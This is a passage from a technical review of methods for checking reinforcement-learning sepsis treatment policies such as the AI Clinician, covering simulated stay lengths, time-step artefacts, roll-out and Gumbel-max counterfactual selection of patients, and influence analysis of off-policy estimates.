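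The researchers did not test this suspicion on the whole data set, and a flat line has several possible explanations. The plotted pressure is a cluster median, so it changes only when the simulated patient moves to a cluster with a different median, and blood pressure is only one of the variables that define a cluster. Doctors also adjust vasopressors to hold the pressure at a target. When they succeed, the records show a high dose and a steady pressure, and a model built from transition counts will reproduce that pattern.

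The problem also arises without clustered states. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained neural networks on hourly data from 33,779 sepsis patients to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. They gave the networks the real doses, zero doses or the real doses in shuffled order. Across the three conditions, the prediction error varied by no more than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the scores and no more than 0.1 for the third. One of the scores, the shock index, is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, so a drug that raises blood pressure should affect it directly.

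Park and colleagues suspect that clinicians' treatment varies too little to have a measurable effect on outcomes, but they concede that the networks may have failed to learn from the doses. The shortest prediction horizon was six hours, which is too long to detect a response that takes minutes. Still, if a large network predicts almost as well with the wrong doses as with the right ones, a table of transitions from similar records may not capture the drug's effect either.

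### Why simulated stays end too early

Several roll-outs for the other patient in the paper, a man with lung cancer, also ended within hours, although the average intensive-care stay lasts 3.3 days. To find out whether the policy or the transition model was responsible, Ji and colleagues simulated stays under the behaviour policy, which gives patients what clinicians usually gave. The transitions and the behaviour policy both came from the training data, so the simulated stays should have been about as long as the real ones.

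The lengths of real stays roughly followed a bell curve, with many stays still in progress at step 20, when the data end. In the simulation, short stays were much more common, and the number of stays fell steadily as length increased.

Part of the cause is the way the AI Clinician's code prepares the data. It keeps at most 20 steps of each stay, from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it. If the patient is still in intensive care at that point, the code adds an artificial transition to survival or death, depending on the outcome at 90 days. This gives the model a reward to learn from for every stay, but it makes the cut-off look like a discharge.

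The model's predictions depend only on the current state and action, not on how many steps have passed. Any stay still in progress at step 20 ends there, and the model can fit those endings only by raising the probability of an ending at earlier steps. Ji and colleagues confirmed this in the training data, where the model's average probability of an ending before step 20 was higher than the share of stays that actually ended.

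As an extreme example, suppose every patient remains in the same state and gets the same treatment for all 20 steps, and nobody leaves intensive care. Each stay then adds 19 transitions back to the same state and one artificial ending, so the model estimates a 5% chance of an ending at every step. In the simulation, 23% of patients leave within 5 steps and 40% within 10, although no real patient left.

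The error matters most for very sick patients. Someone who is critically ill at step 20 may survive only after weeks of further care, but the processed record shows a direct jump from critical illness to survival. The model therefore gives every patient in that state a chance of the same jump, even on the first day.

### Why an earlier check missed it

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that the transition model was very accurate. They simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy and found a mean length of 14.51 steps and a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 14.42 steps and 22.5% in the data. Ji and colleagues point out in a footnote that averages can match even when the distributions differ.

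The problem is worse than the footnote suggests, because the average simulated and real lengths would match for almost any data. If the simulation has no upper limit, the 5% chance of ending at each step in the example above gives a mean length of 1/0.05 = 20 steps. That equals the real length, even though the simulated stays look nothing like the real ones.

The same holds in general. Let N(s) be the number of visits to state s in the data, N₀(s) the number of stays that start there, and P(s | s′) the share of visits to s′ that lead directly to s. Every visit is either the start of a stay or follows another visit, so

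N(s) = N₀(s) + Σ N(s′) × P(s | s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. The expected number of visits in the simulation obeys the same equations, because the model takes its probabilities from the same counts. If the simulated stays have the same starting states as the real ones, they must also have the same mean length and the same mortality, whether or not the next state really depends only on the present one. The small differences in the reply could come from random variation and from the rare transitions that the developers excluded. The check would reveal a programming error, but it says almost nothing about whether the model describes patients well.

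The spread of the lengths is more informative, and one can recover it from the reply. Komorowski and colleagues ran the simulation in batches of 2,500 stays and give a standard deviation of 0.23 steps for the simulated length. This must be the variation between batch averages, since their figure for mortality, 0.86 percentage points, is close to what chance alone would produce between batches of that size. For individual stays, the standard deviation is therefore about

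0.23 × √2,500 ≈ 11.5 steps

In the real data it was 3.75. The simulated stays varied about three times as much as the real ones. Many were far too short, and some were far too long.

Researchers could correct the endings by leaving out the artificial transitions, but they would also lose the 90-day outcomes of everyone still in intensive care at step 20. They could instead add elapsed time to the state, but this would divide the patients into even smaller groups, and small groups are already a problem for this policy.

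### Leaving intensive care on vasopressors

Ji and colleagues next counted how many stays that ended in survival had a vasopressor dose in their last step. They called a dose large if it was in the upper half of non-zero doses.

| Stays that ended in 90-day survival | Any vasopressor in the last step | Large dose in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges in the training data (8,271) | 4.9% | 2.6% |
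| Training stays cut off at step 20 (1,714) | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Roll-outs under the learned policy that ended in discharge | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The cut-off directly explains little of this gap. Even with the 1,714 cut-off stays added to the 8,271 discharges, only about 6% of the total ended on vasopressors.

Most of the increase must come from the learned policy, because by the same calculation as for length and mortality, roll-outs under the clinicians' own policy would end on vasopressors about as often as real stays did. The learned policy recommends vasopressors more often overall, which by itself raises the share of roll-outs that end on them. It also tends to favour a rarely used action if even one of the few patients who received it went straight to the survival state.

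The training data contain only six uses of the recommended action in the heart-surgery patient's state, so the first transition in each of her roll-outs repeats what happened to one of those six patients. Two of the roll-outs ended immediately. At least one of the six real stays must therefore have ended right after the dose, so her chance of immediate discharge in the model is at least one in six. The paper doesn't report whether that stay ended in a real discharge or at the cut-off.

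The 4-hour steps may also have contributed. Because the data keep only the highest vasopressor dose in each step, a patient who received the drug for the first twenty minutes of a step and left intensive care at the end of it counts as having been discharged on vasopressors. Ji and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the 4.9%, but they did not check it against the original infusion times.

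### What fixed time steps hide

Jeter and colleagues warned in 2019 that a policy trained on 4-hour steps could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure falls to 50 for half an hour, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure stays at 75 for the rest of the step. The average is about 72, above the usual target of 65. In the data, the patient has normal blood pressure and is on a vasopressor. If she survives, the treatment looks like a good choice for someone with normal blood pressure. The six patients in the flagged state would fit this description, since most measurements there are normal.

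Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps are coarse. They defended them as an initial compromise between having enough data in each step and being able to model sudden changes, and said that later versions might use shorter steps.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much fixed time steps distort patient records. It covers 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Clinicians adjust insulin, like vasopressors, quickly in response to measurements, and half of the increases in insulin after a high glucose reading came within 14 minutes. When the researchers divided the records into fixed steps of one to four hours, more than 70% of readings fell within the same step as the insulin change that followed, and the share grew with the length of the step.

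The resulting error depends on how researchers pair states with actions. If the state is an average over the same hours as the action, as in the blood pressure example, it already includes the drug's effect. Researchers can avoid this by taking the state from the previous step, but then the high glucose reading that prompted the insulin increase appears after it. A model could then learn that insulin raises glucose.

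Frost and colleagues tested the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. They trained three algorithms on the same simulated records, with either the original timing or fixed time steps, then let the resulting policies treat virtual patients. Every policy trained on 4-hour steps did worse than the policy that had generated the records, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. A standard retrospective evaluation did not reveal this. For the policies trained on 2-hour or 4-hour steps, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved.

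These results don't transfer directly to the AI Clinician. None of the three algorithms uses a transition model. The simulator also set the time between decisions at random, whereas a real doctor acts sooner when a patient gets worse. Insulin control is also a simpler problem than sepsis, with far fewer variables.

Sun and Tang found no clear evidence that 4-hour steps made sepsis policies worse. In their more stable set-up, policies that learned from 1-, 2- and 4-hour steps all scored about 94.9 out of 100 on 4-hour data, and clinicians scored 94.1. On hourly data, the 2-hour policy scored 96.3 and the 8-hour policy 93.3, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The ranking changed when they used a neural network to estimate clinicians' behaviour during training. But all of these scores come from records divided into fixed time steps, and in the diabetes simulator a score of that kind did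 not reflect the damage.

Shorter steps also create more decisions on which the policy and the clinicians can disagree, so fewer patients count towards the score. In Sun and Tang's validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with 8-hour steps but at most 80 with 1-hour steps.

### What one case can prove

In the 2019 dispute, Jeter and colleagues had already based an argument on a single patient. Their plot showed that the patient's blood pressure was below 65 for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and their reconstructed model recommended no treatment. They concluded that the AI Clinician had failed to learn when low blood pressure needs treatment.

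Komorowski and colleagues replied that nobody could draw conclusions about their system from one cherry-picked patient and a different model. They rejected "proof-by-example" in general, because living systems always produce outliers. They also asked about the clinical context, since the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressors.

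They were right about this case. Without the notes, no one can tell whether the doctors had a good reason to accept the low pressure.

The point about outliers is weaker as a general objection. Patients vary, but the AI Clinician gives the same recommendation to everyone in a state. If that recommendation is wrong for a typical patient in the state, it will be wrong for most of the others too. One case can therefore reveal a fault in the policy, but it can't show how common such faults are, especially when researchers have deliberately looked for an unusual case. It also seldom shows what caused the fault.

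Ji and colleagues write that their two patients do not prove that anything is fundamentally wrong with the model. They used the cases to decide what to count. The evidence for early endings and for discharges on vasopressors comes from thousands of stays and does not depend on either patient, but the suspicion about blood pressure is still based on the roll-outs of one patient.

The review has limits too. The researchers chose both patients because something about them looked wrong, and they reviewed no ordinary cases for comparison, so it is unclear how often a clinician would object to the policy's other recommendations. They also knew how each stay had ended. The woman recovered with little further treatment, but her recovery doesn't show what the larger doses would have done to her. Only one of the paper's four authors, Sanjat Kanjilal, is a physician, and the paper mentions no second,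 independent reading of the notes.

The reviewed policy was a replication of the AI Clinician, so the original may recommend a different treatment in a similar state. The early-discharge bias is more likely to affect both, because the replication used the developers' published code, including the step that adds the artificial endings.

Ji and colleagues intended the review as the first round of a cycle in which researchers correct the model and then inspect it again. Their paper does not report a corrected model, so it is unknown whether corrections would remove the strange recommendations or whether a second review would find new ones.

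## Selecting patients whose predicted outcome looks too good

A search for bad outcomes would have missed the heart-surgery patient, because she survived. Ji and colleagues found their other patient, the man with lung cancer, with a different rule, which selects patients who did much worse than the model predicts they would have done under the learned policy, regardless of how unusual their treatment was.

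### Comparing simulated outcomes with recorded ones

For every stay in the test data, the researchers ran five roll-outs under the learned policy from the patient's first recorded state. They averaged the five rewards and subtracted the reward the patient actually had. They then averaged these differences over all patients with the same starting state s:

gap(s) = mean of (average reward of five roll-outs − recorded reward)

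Rewards are ±100, so the gap can be at most 200, ignoring the discount. It reaches 200 when every patient who started in the state died and every roll-out ended in survival. Ji and colleagues inspected patients from the states with the largest gaps because they expected extreme cases to expose more faults in the model than typical ones.

A large gap can arise even if the model is accurate and the policy is no better than the clinicians. Suppose 90% of patients survive whether the policy or the clinicians choose the treatment. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die, and for each of them the chance that all five roll-outs end in survival is 0.9⁵, or 59%. About 59 patients would therefore have the largest possible gap by chance alone. Averaging by starting state reduces this problem only if many patients share the state. Here, the standard error of the gap is about 13 points with 25 patients in the state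 and 66 points with only one. The paper doesn't report how many patients started in the state it chose.

It would help to also simulate the clinicians' usual treatment from the same state. The difference between the two sets of roll-outs is the policy's predicted benefit. The difference between the usual-care roll-outs and the recorded outcomes comes from chance or model error. Ji and colleagues' gap is the sum of these two differences, so the reviewer has to work out from the patient's notes why it is large.

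### The man with lung cancer

They chose a state in which the patient died within 90 days according to the records, but all the roll-outs ended in survival. The man had collapsed, apparently from heart or lung failure. His doctors took him straight to the cardiac catheterisation laboratory and ruled out a heart attack. Chest imaging showed a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass in its lower lobe. The mass was stage IIIA lung cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes but not to other organs. The tumour most likely caused both his collapse and a pneumonia behind the blocked airway.

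A chest tube drained more than a litre of fluid, and he improved quickly. In intensive care he received antibiotics and vasopressors, which his doctors began to reduce 44 hours into the recorded window. But he still had the tumour, and twelve days after the window ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, partly because the chemotherapy he needed would have been so hard on him. He died shortly afterwards.

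The policy recommended restricting fluids and vasopressors. Two of the five roll-outs ended after four hours and another after twelve, partly because the model is biased towards early discharge. Ji and colleagues judged that the recommended treatment would have changed the course of his illness very little. To survive, he would have needed aggressive chemotherapy, antibiotics and careful support of his circulation, and the model cannot recommend chemotherapy or antibiotics.

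The model's state did not include his cancer, so the model grouped him with patients who had similar measurements but perhaps a much more treatable illness. The 2018 paper lists the Elixhauser index, a summary of chronic illnesses that covers cancer, as a variable, but the AI Clinician's published code leaves it out. Adding the index would create another problem. Hospitals assign the diagnosis codes behind it at discharge, so the model would have information on the first day that the doctors did not yet have.

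The reward is also a poor fit for this patient because it depends only on survival at 90 days, and by the end the goal of his care was comfort. The AI Clinician's exclusion rule for comfort care would not have removed him, because he died too long after the window ended. When a patient like him is in the training data, his death lowers the estimated value of fluid and vasopressor decisions that had little to do with it.

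The review gives good reason to reject the predicted survival, but it doesn't show that the policy's treatment would have harmed him. The two selection rules find different problems. A rule that flags aggressive treatment would probably have missed this man, because the policy recommended restraint. The heart-surgery patient could not have had a positive gap, because she already had the best possible outcome.

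### Replaying the same patient's luck

A roll-out simulates a new patient who starts in the same state, without accounting for what happened to the real patient afterwards. A year earlier, two members of the same group, Oberst and Sontag (2019), had proposed a method that does account for this. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, they ask what would have happened to a particular patient if doctors had followed the learned policy. They compare this to a malpractice case, where a court must decide whether the injury would have occurred without the doctor's mistake.

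Answering it requires a structural causal model, in which the next state is a fixed function of the present state, the action and unobserved noise that accounts for all the randomness. The method gets some information about this noise from the recorded outcome and reuses that information with a different action.

Let pⱼ be the probability that the patient moves to state j after the clinicians' treatment. The Gumbel-max model gives each possible next state a score,

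log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

and each uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. The patient moves to the state with the highest score. Noise of this form has a Gumbel distribution, and with it each state wins with exactly the probability pⱼ.

The computer next looks for noise consistent with the record, most simply by drawing many sets of noise values and keeping those for which the recorded next state has the highest score. It then replaces each pⱼ with p′ⱼ, the probability under the policy's treatment, and recomputes the scores with the same noise. The state with the highest score is now the counterfactual next state. The procedure continues from that state, using noise inferred from the next recorded transition.

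Suppose a patient died in a state with three possible outcomes. This is one set of noise values that is consistent with the death:

| Outcome | Probability, clinicians' treatment | Noise | Score | Probability, policy's treatment | Score with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | 30% | 0.4 | −0.80 | 50% | −0.29 |
| Stays ill | 50% | −0.3 | −0.99 | 40% | −1.22 |
| Dies | 20% | 1.1 | −0.51 | 10% | −1.20 |

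With this noise, death has the highest score under the clinicians' treatment and recovery has the highest score under the policy's, so the patient would have recovered under the policy. If the noise for death had been 3.0 instead of 1.1, the patient would have died under either treatment. Over all the noise values consistent with the observed death, the patient recovers 39% of the time under the policy's treatment, stays ill 11% of the time and dies 50% of the time. In new roll-outs from the same state, the patient dies 10% of the time. The counterfactual probability of death is higher because the patient's actual death suggests that the noise was unfavourable.

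Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. If the recorded outcome was i, the counterfactual outcome cannot be j when

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

The outcome can change from i to j only if the new treatment raises the probability of j relative to that of i. The Gumbel-max model guarantees this because it keeps the noise fixed, so only a change in the probabilities can change the outcome. In the example, the policy's treatment multiplies the probability of recovery by 1.67, of staying ill by 0.8 and of death by 0.5. A patient who recovered under the clinicians' treatment would certainly have recovered under the policy's too. A patient who stayed ill might have recovered but could not have died.

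Of the patients who stayed ill, 24.5% would have recovered. Averaging over all three groups gives

0.3 × 100% + 0.5 × 24.5% + 0.2 × 38.7% ≈ 50%

which is the recovery rate the model predicted for the policy's treatment in the first place. Oberst and Sontag prove that this holds for whole stays too. The method therefore can't correct a model that is too optimistic on average. It only divides the predicted benefit among individual patients, so that a doctor can check the ones who supposedly gain most.

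### The synthetic sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag tested the method in a simple sepsis simulator, where they could measure a policy's true performance. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and the available treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and is discharged when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The reward is +1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

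The simulated doctors followed a policy computed with full knowledge of the simulator, except that they took a random alternative action 5% of the time. The researchers estimated transition probabilities by counting transitions in the data from 1,000 of these doctors' patients, then computed a new policy from those estimates. They deliberately left glucose and diabetes out of the data. They also set the model to treat any action not recorded in a given state as fatal, so the learned policy never chose such an action.

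They also repeated the experiment with both variables included. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions of each version.

| Policy and method | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy, observed reward | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Learned policy, weighted importance sampling on the training patients | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, weighted importance sampling on new patients | 0.32 | −0.04 |
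| Learned policy, simulated with the learned model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, true reward | −0.27 | −0.19 |

With the two variables hidden, both estimates based on the training patients ranked the learned policy above the doctors, although the policy was much worse. The importance sampling estimate was very unstable, with 95% of the repetitions between −0.42 and 0.99. The model's estimate varied less but was further from the truth. In the main experiment, averaging the counterfactual outcomes gave a similarly optimistic result, as the theory predicts.

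The researchers then drew five counterfactual stays for each of the 1,000 patients and took the most common outcome. They sorted patients into nine groups by recorded and counterfactual outcome (death, discharge or neither). They focused on the 10% of patients who had died but were predicted to be discharged under the learned policy.

In one of these stays, the patient's glucose was dangerously low at several steps, but the policy would have stopped treatment. All five counterfactual stays ended in a quick discharge. The model had no glucose variable. Because glucose problems were fairly rare in the training data, patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, and the model learned that stopping treatment was safe for all such patients. A doctor with the full chart could see the mistake immediately.

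The review found a real fault, but the right-hand column of the table suggests that the policy would still have done much worse than the doctors if that fault had been corrected. With glucose and diabetes included, its true reward was −0.19, compared with the doctors' 0.31. The full model has 1,440 states instead of 144, so 1,000 patients provide much less data for each. Oberst and Sontag say they can't separate the effects of hidden variables from those of small samples. They also knew which variables they had hidden, and they did not compare their selected patients with randomly chosen ones. The experiment therefore shows that the method can lead a reviewer to a serious fault, but not that it finds faults faster than a simpler rule.

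### Other causal models fit the same data

No patient receives two treatments at the same moment, so data cannot show how one person's outcomes under both are related. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes and two causal models that predict the same probabilities for each treatment. For a patient who had outcome 2, the other treatment would have led to outcome 3 under the first model and outcome 4 under the second. Stability rules out outcome 3, because the other treatment makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag leave open whether any model besides Gumbel-max satisfies stability when there are more than two outcomes.

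Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, showed that others do. They also argue that stability can allow results it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a treatment leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, lowers the chance of a better one from 30% to 20% and raises the chance of the best from 50% to 60%. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. For an untreated patient who had the better outcome, stability still allows a bad outcome under treatment, because the treatment makes "better" less likely relative to "bad". The Gumbel-max model gives this a probability of about 6%.

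A later paper, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), gives an assumption that would make Gumbel-max unique. The assumption is that each outcome results from adding independent noise to a score for every possibility and taking the one with the highest total. This is a convenient way to describe a random choice, but there is no obvious reason a patient's physiology should work that way.

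In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of causal model as a design decision. They train a family of models that includes Gumbel-max and pick the one that gives, for example, the least variable estimate of a treatment's effect. This helps in estimating an average, because every model in the family implies the same correct average, but it gives no reason to believe what the chosen model implies about one patient. They also show that Gumbel-max doesn't keep outcomes unchanged as often as possible. In the three-outcome example, Gumbel-max gives 77.7% of patients the same outcome under both treatments, while another model that satisfies stability reaches 80%. That other model gives the patient who died a 50% chance of recovery instead of 39%.

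One can instead calculate the range of answers from all the models that fit. Haugh and Singal do this for a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer refused to pay for scans, to bound the probability that the scans would have saved her. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for the range that are fast enough for larger models. They add a second assumption, monotonicity. Under it, an outcome that happened cannot become less likely in the counterfactual than in a new roll-out, and one that could have happened but didn't cannot become more likely. For the patient who died in the example, the chance of recovery under the policy's treatment depends on the assumptions as follows:

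| Assumption | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| Only the outcome probabilities for each treatment | 0–100% |
| Stability | 0–50% |
| Stability and monotonicity | 10–50% |
| Gumbel-max | 39% |

The 39% figure depends as much on the chosen noise as on the data. A reviewer who sees only that figure, or five simulated stays from the same model, can't tell how much it would change under another reasonable model.

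In a simulated sepsis task, Lally and colleagues found that the range for a single transition was about 14 percentage points wide on average, and this uncertainty builds up over a stay. They also looked for the treatment sequence with the best guaranteed result across all compatible models. Its worst-case reward averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for the sequence that looked best under Gumbel-max. However, the Gumbel-max sequence did better on average for one patient with a very bad outcome, though neither sequence reliably improved on what had actually happened.

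These ranges are still calculated as if the transition probabilities were known. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also allow for errors from limited data. They search for the fewest treatment changes that would have achieved a chosen average outcome under every compatible model, and find that using Gumbel-max often gives too few. They could not make that comparison for sepsis because the Gumbel-max calculation was too slow.

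Lally and colleagues' method would probably give very wide intervals for the rare actions in the AI Clinician. It requires all the intervals in a model to be right at the same time, which makes each one wider than it would be alone. With 1,000 uncertain transitions and an overall confidence of 90%, six survivors out of six give an interval for the survival rate of about 19% to 100%. From an interval that wide, the reviewer could at least see that little data supports the predicted benefit.

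Neither version would have caught the missing glucose variable, because both assume that no hidden factor affects treatment and outcome. When a hidden factor makes the transition probabilities wrong, the true value can lie outside the range.

### Choosing between roll-outs and counterfactuals

Ji and colleagues preferred roll-outs because they are simpler to apply and need no extra causal assumptions. They also note that they tested their approach on real patients, while the 2019 method had only a synthetic test. Roll-outs still depend on the learned transition probabilities, and any errors in those affect both methods.

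The counterfactual method has one clear advantage over the roll-out rule. If the policy agrees with the doctors at every step of a stay, the counterfactual stay is identical to the recorded one under any causal model. A patient who died despite receiving exactly the recommended treatment therefore has a gap of zero, whereas the same patient can have a gap of 200 under the roll-out rule. Researchers can get much of this benefit without Gumbel noise by starting the roll-outs at the first step where the policy and the doctors disagree, and leaving out patients for whom they never disagree.

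Holding the noise fixed could still have led to the same mistake about the man with lung cancer as the five roll-outs made. Oberst and Sontag's model draws the noise independently at each time step, so it treats a death as bad luck at one moment, but lung cancer worsens a patient's chances at every step. If a counterfactual stay reaches discharge before the step at which the real patient died, the unfavourable noise at that step is never used, and the simulated patient survives.

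## Selecting the records that most change the estimated value of a policy

The counterfactual method of Oberst and Sontag selects whole stays, so the reviewer still has to find the part of the stay that matters. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for selecting single time steps. It finds the records that most affect a policy's estimated value, so that a clinician can check whether those records are sound. Each record is one transition, made up of the patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the next state.

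### Influence and fitted Q-evaluation

Let v̂ be the estimated value of the policy from all the records, and v̂₋ⱼ the estimate after deleting record j. The influence of that record is

Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂

A negative influence means that the record was raising the estimate. To decide which records to flag, the researchers divide the size of the influence by the size of the estimate:

|Iⱼ| / |v̂|

In their experiments, they flagged a record if this ratio was above 5%.

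The effect of deleting a record depends on how one estimates the value. Gottesman and colleagues mainly use fitted Q-evaluation. For a given state and treatment, it estimates the total reward a patient would collect by receiving that treatment now and following the policy afterwards. The nearest-neighbour version works as follows:

1. Take a record and look up the treatment the policy would give in the patient's next state.
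2. Find all records of patients who received that treatment in a similar state. These are the neighbours.
3. Average the neighbours' current values, apply the discount and add the record's own reward. The result is the record's new value.
4. Do this for every record, and repeat until the rewards at the end of each stay have carried back to its beginning.

In symbols, if the state x and treatment a have N neighbours, and neighbour k has reward rₖ and next state x′ₖ, then

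q̂(x, a) = (1/N) Σ [rₖ + γ q̂(x′ₖ, π(x′ₖ))]

where π(x′ₖ) is the policy's treatment in the next state. The policy's estimated value is the average of q̂ over the first records of all patients whose first treatment matched the policy's.

Suppose six patients start in similar states, receive the policy's treatment and finish their stays after one step. Five have a return of 0 and one has a return of 1, so the estimate is 1/6. Deleting the one success lowers it to 0, an influence of −1/6, or 100% of the estimate. Deleting one of the failures raises it to 1/5, an influence of 1/30, or 20%. In general, deleting a record with return g from N neighbours changes their average by

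(v̂ − g) / (N − 1)

With a 5% threshold, a reviewer would see all six records. With 600 records in the same proportions, deleting a success would change the estimate by only 0.8%, and no records would be flagged.

The percentage also depends on how the researchers score the outcomes. If a death counts as −1 and survival as 0, the estimate for the same six patients is −5/6, and deleting the survivor changes it by 20% instead of 100%. On the AI Clinician's ±100 scale, the change is 50%. A 5% threshold can therefore be strict with one reward and lenient with another for the same patients. A threshold in units of the outcome, such as percentage points of survival, would avoid this.

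Deleting each record and refitting the model would take too long with thousands of records. Gottesman and colleagues derived exact formulas for each record's influence on the estimate, covering the nearest-neighbour and linear versions and several forms of importance sampling. In the nearest-neighbour version, computing all the influences takes less time than the evaluation itself.

### Rare records are not always influential

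A record strongly influences the estimated value of a policy if it has few neighbours, its treatment is one the policy would give, and it leads to a return that differs from what the model would predict without it. The researchers illustrated this by simulating an agent moving across a plane and deleting most of the records in two regions. One region lay on the way to a reward, and its remaining records had much more influence than records in a crowded region. The records left in the other region had almost no influence because the path from there led to no reward.

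Influence analysis can miss a recommendation that a rarity rule would catch. In the AI Clinician state that Ji and colleagues inspected, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived. If survival is treated as the direct result of that decision, deleting any one of these patients leaves the survival rate at 100%, so each has an influence of zero. The analysis can detect a small group whose outcomes differ, but when the outcomes are the same by chance, the estimate looks stable.

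### The three verdicts

If no record exceeds the threshold, the evaluation appears reliable, but Gottesman and colleagues stress that it could still fail in ways the method doesn't check.

If some records exceed the threshold, a clinician judges whether each is representative, meaning that a patient in that state who received that treatment would probably reach the recorded next state. If the clinician accepts all of them, the researchers can keep some confidence in the estimate. If the clinician rejects one, they can declare the estimate unreliable, delete the record and recompute, or limit the estimate to patients whose predicted course doesn't depend on that record.

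Deleting records because their outcomes are unlikely is risky. In the example with six patients, a clinician might call the one success atypical, and deleting it would lower the estimate to zero. But if the treatment works for one patient in six, the original estimate was right. A wrong measurement or time is a good reason to correct or delete a record, but a surprising outcome alone is not.

The third verdict, that the policy cannot be evaluated, can be reached without a clinician. Gottesman and colleagues draw this conclusion when an influential record leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, because the data then cannot show what would happen next. The record still shows which patients and treatments are missing from the data.

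This check matters because the estimator assigns a future reward of zero at such a gap, just as it does at the end of a stay. If every reward is zero or negative, as in the hypotension study below, zero is the best possible future reward, so a gap in the data can make a policy look better. The check works only for methods that use neighbours, because a linear model or a neural network produces a value for every combination of state and treatment, including those that no patient ever had. Even with neighbours, the check passes if there is only one similar patient.

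### One record can stand for a sequence

Suppose many stays lead to a state in which only one patient received the treatments the policy recommends next. Five consecutive records from that patient's stay lead to a reward of 1, and no other patient has similar records. Deleting the fifth record removes the reward, and deleting any earlier one breaks the path to it, with the same effect on the estimate for every patient who depends on that path. The method would therefore flag all five records, although they represent one patient's unusual course.

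Gottesman and colleagues found such sequences common in practice. They propose showing the clinician only one record from each, which in this example cuts the work from five reviews to one. But an error could be in any of the five records, so the clinician also needs to see the steps around the selected one. In the intensive-care study, the charts included the time before and after each flagged record.

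### The cancer simulation

The researchers first tested the three verdicts in a simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate a policy's true value. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months, then none until month 30. The simulated doctors mostly followed this plan but sometimes chose at random. The table shows the four data sets in the paper.

| Simulated data | Flagged records | Verdict | Error in the estimated value |
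|---|---|---|---|
| Many observations, predictable response | None | Appears reliable | Under 1% |
| Fewer observations, predictable response | A sequence that ends with no neighbour | Cannot be evaluated | 38% |
| Somewhat random response | Several, all close to the expected course | A clinician would accept them | 8% |
| More random response, with extreme outliers | Several that start near the expected course and then leave it | A clinician would reject them | 23% |

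The verdicts match the errors well, but no clinician reviewed these records. The researchers inferred what a clinician would decide by comparing the flagged records with the expected course of the disease, which they could calculate from the simulator. A clinician with real records would have to rely on experience. One data set for each situation is also too few to measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses a bad estimate.

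The team also applied three forms of importance sampling to a single simulated data set. In that case one deletes whole stays instead of single steps, and the five most influential stays were different for each estimator. A review of the records behind one estimate therefore doesn't vouch for another estimate from the same data. With weighted importance sampling, the influence of a stay with weight wⱼ and return gⱼ is

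wⱼ / (W − wⱼ) × (v̂ − gⱼ)

where W is the sum of all the weights. If one patient has two-thirds of the weight, as in the language-model sepsis policy from the first section, deleting that patient changes the estimate by twice the difference between the estimate and the patient's own return.

### Reviewing records of low blood pressure

The team also ran a test on data from real intensive care patients with acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. They selected 1,733 adult stays from MIMIC-III with at least seven readings of mean arterial pressure at or below 65. To save computing time, they used only 346 of these stays to learn a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it.

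Each state had 29 variables, including past treatment. The 16 possible actions combined four levels of fluid, given as a rapid infusion, with four levels of vasopressor. The reward depended on the next blood pressure and ranged from −1 at a pressure of 40 to 0 at 65 or above. A pressure of at least 55 also scored 0 if the patient was producing enough urine, because doctors worry less about mild hypotension then. The policy chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar records. Because the policy imitated usual care, the review tested the evaluation and not unusual recommendations.

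Six of the 6,863 transitions exceeded the 5% threshold. The paper describes an intensive-care doctor's verdict on two of them.

In the first, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply, but the patient received no treatment. Deleting this transition would have changed the policy's estimated value by 29%. The patient was awake and producing a normal amount of urine, and the pressure was normal just before and after. The doctor concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal value, 80, and reran the analysis, the transition was no longer flagged.

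The team's data preparation may have made this error worse. They described each patient by the lowest blood pressure since the previous decision, so one false reading could represent several hours of normal pressure. The transition probably also had few neighbours, because doctors seldom leave a patient with such a low pressure untreated.

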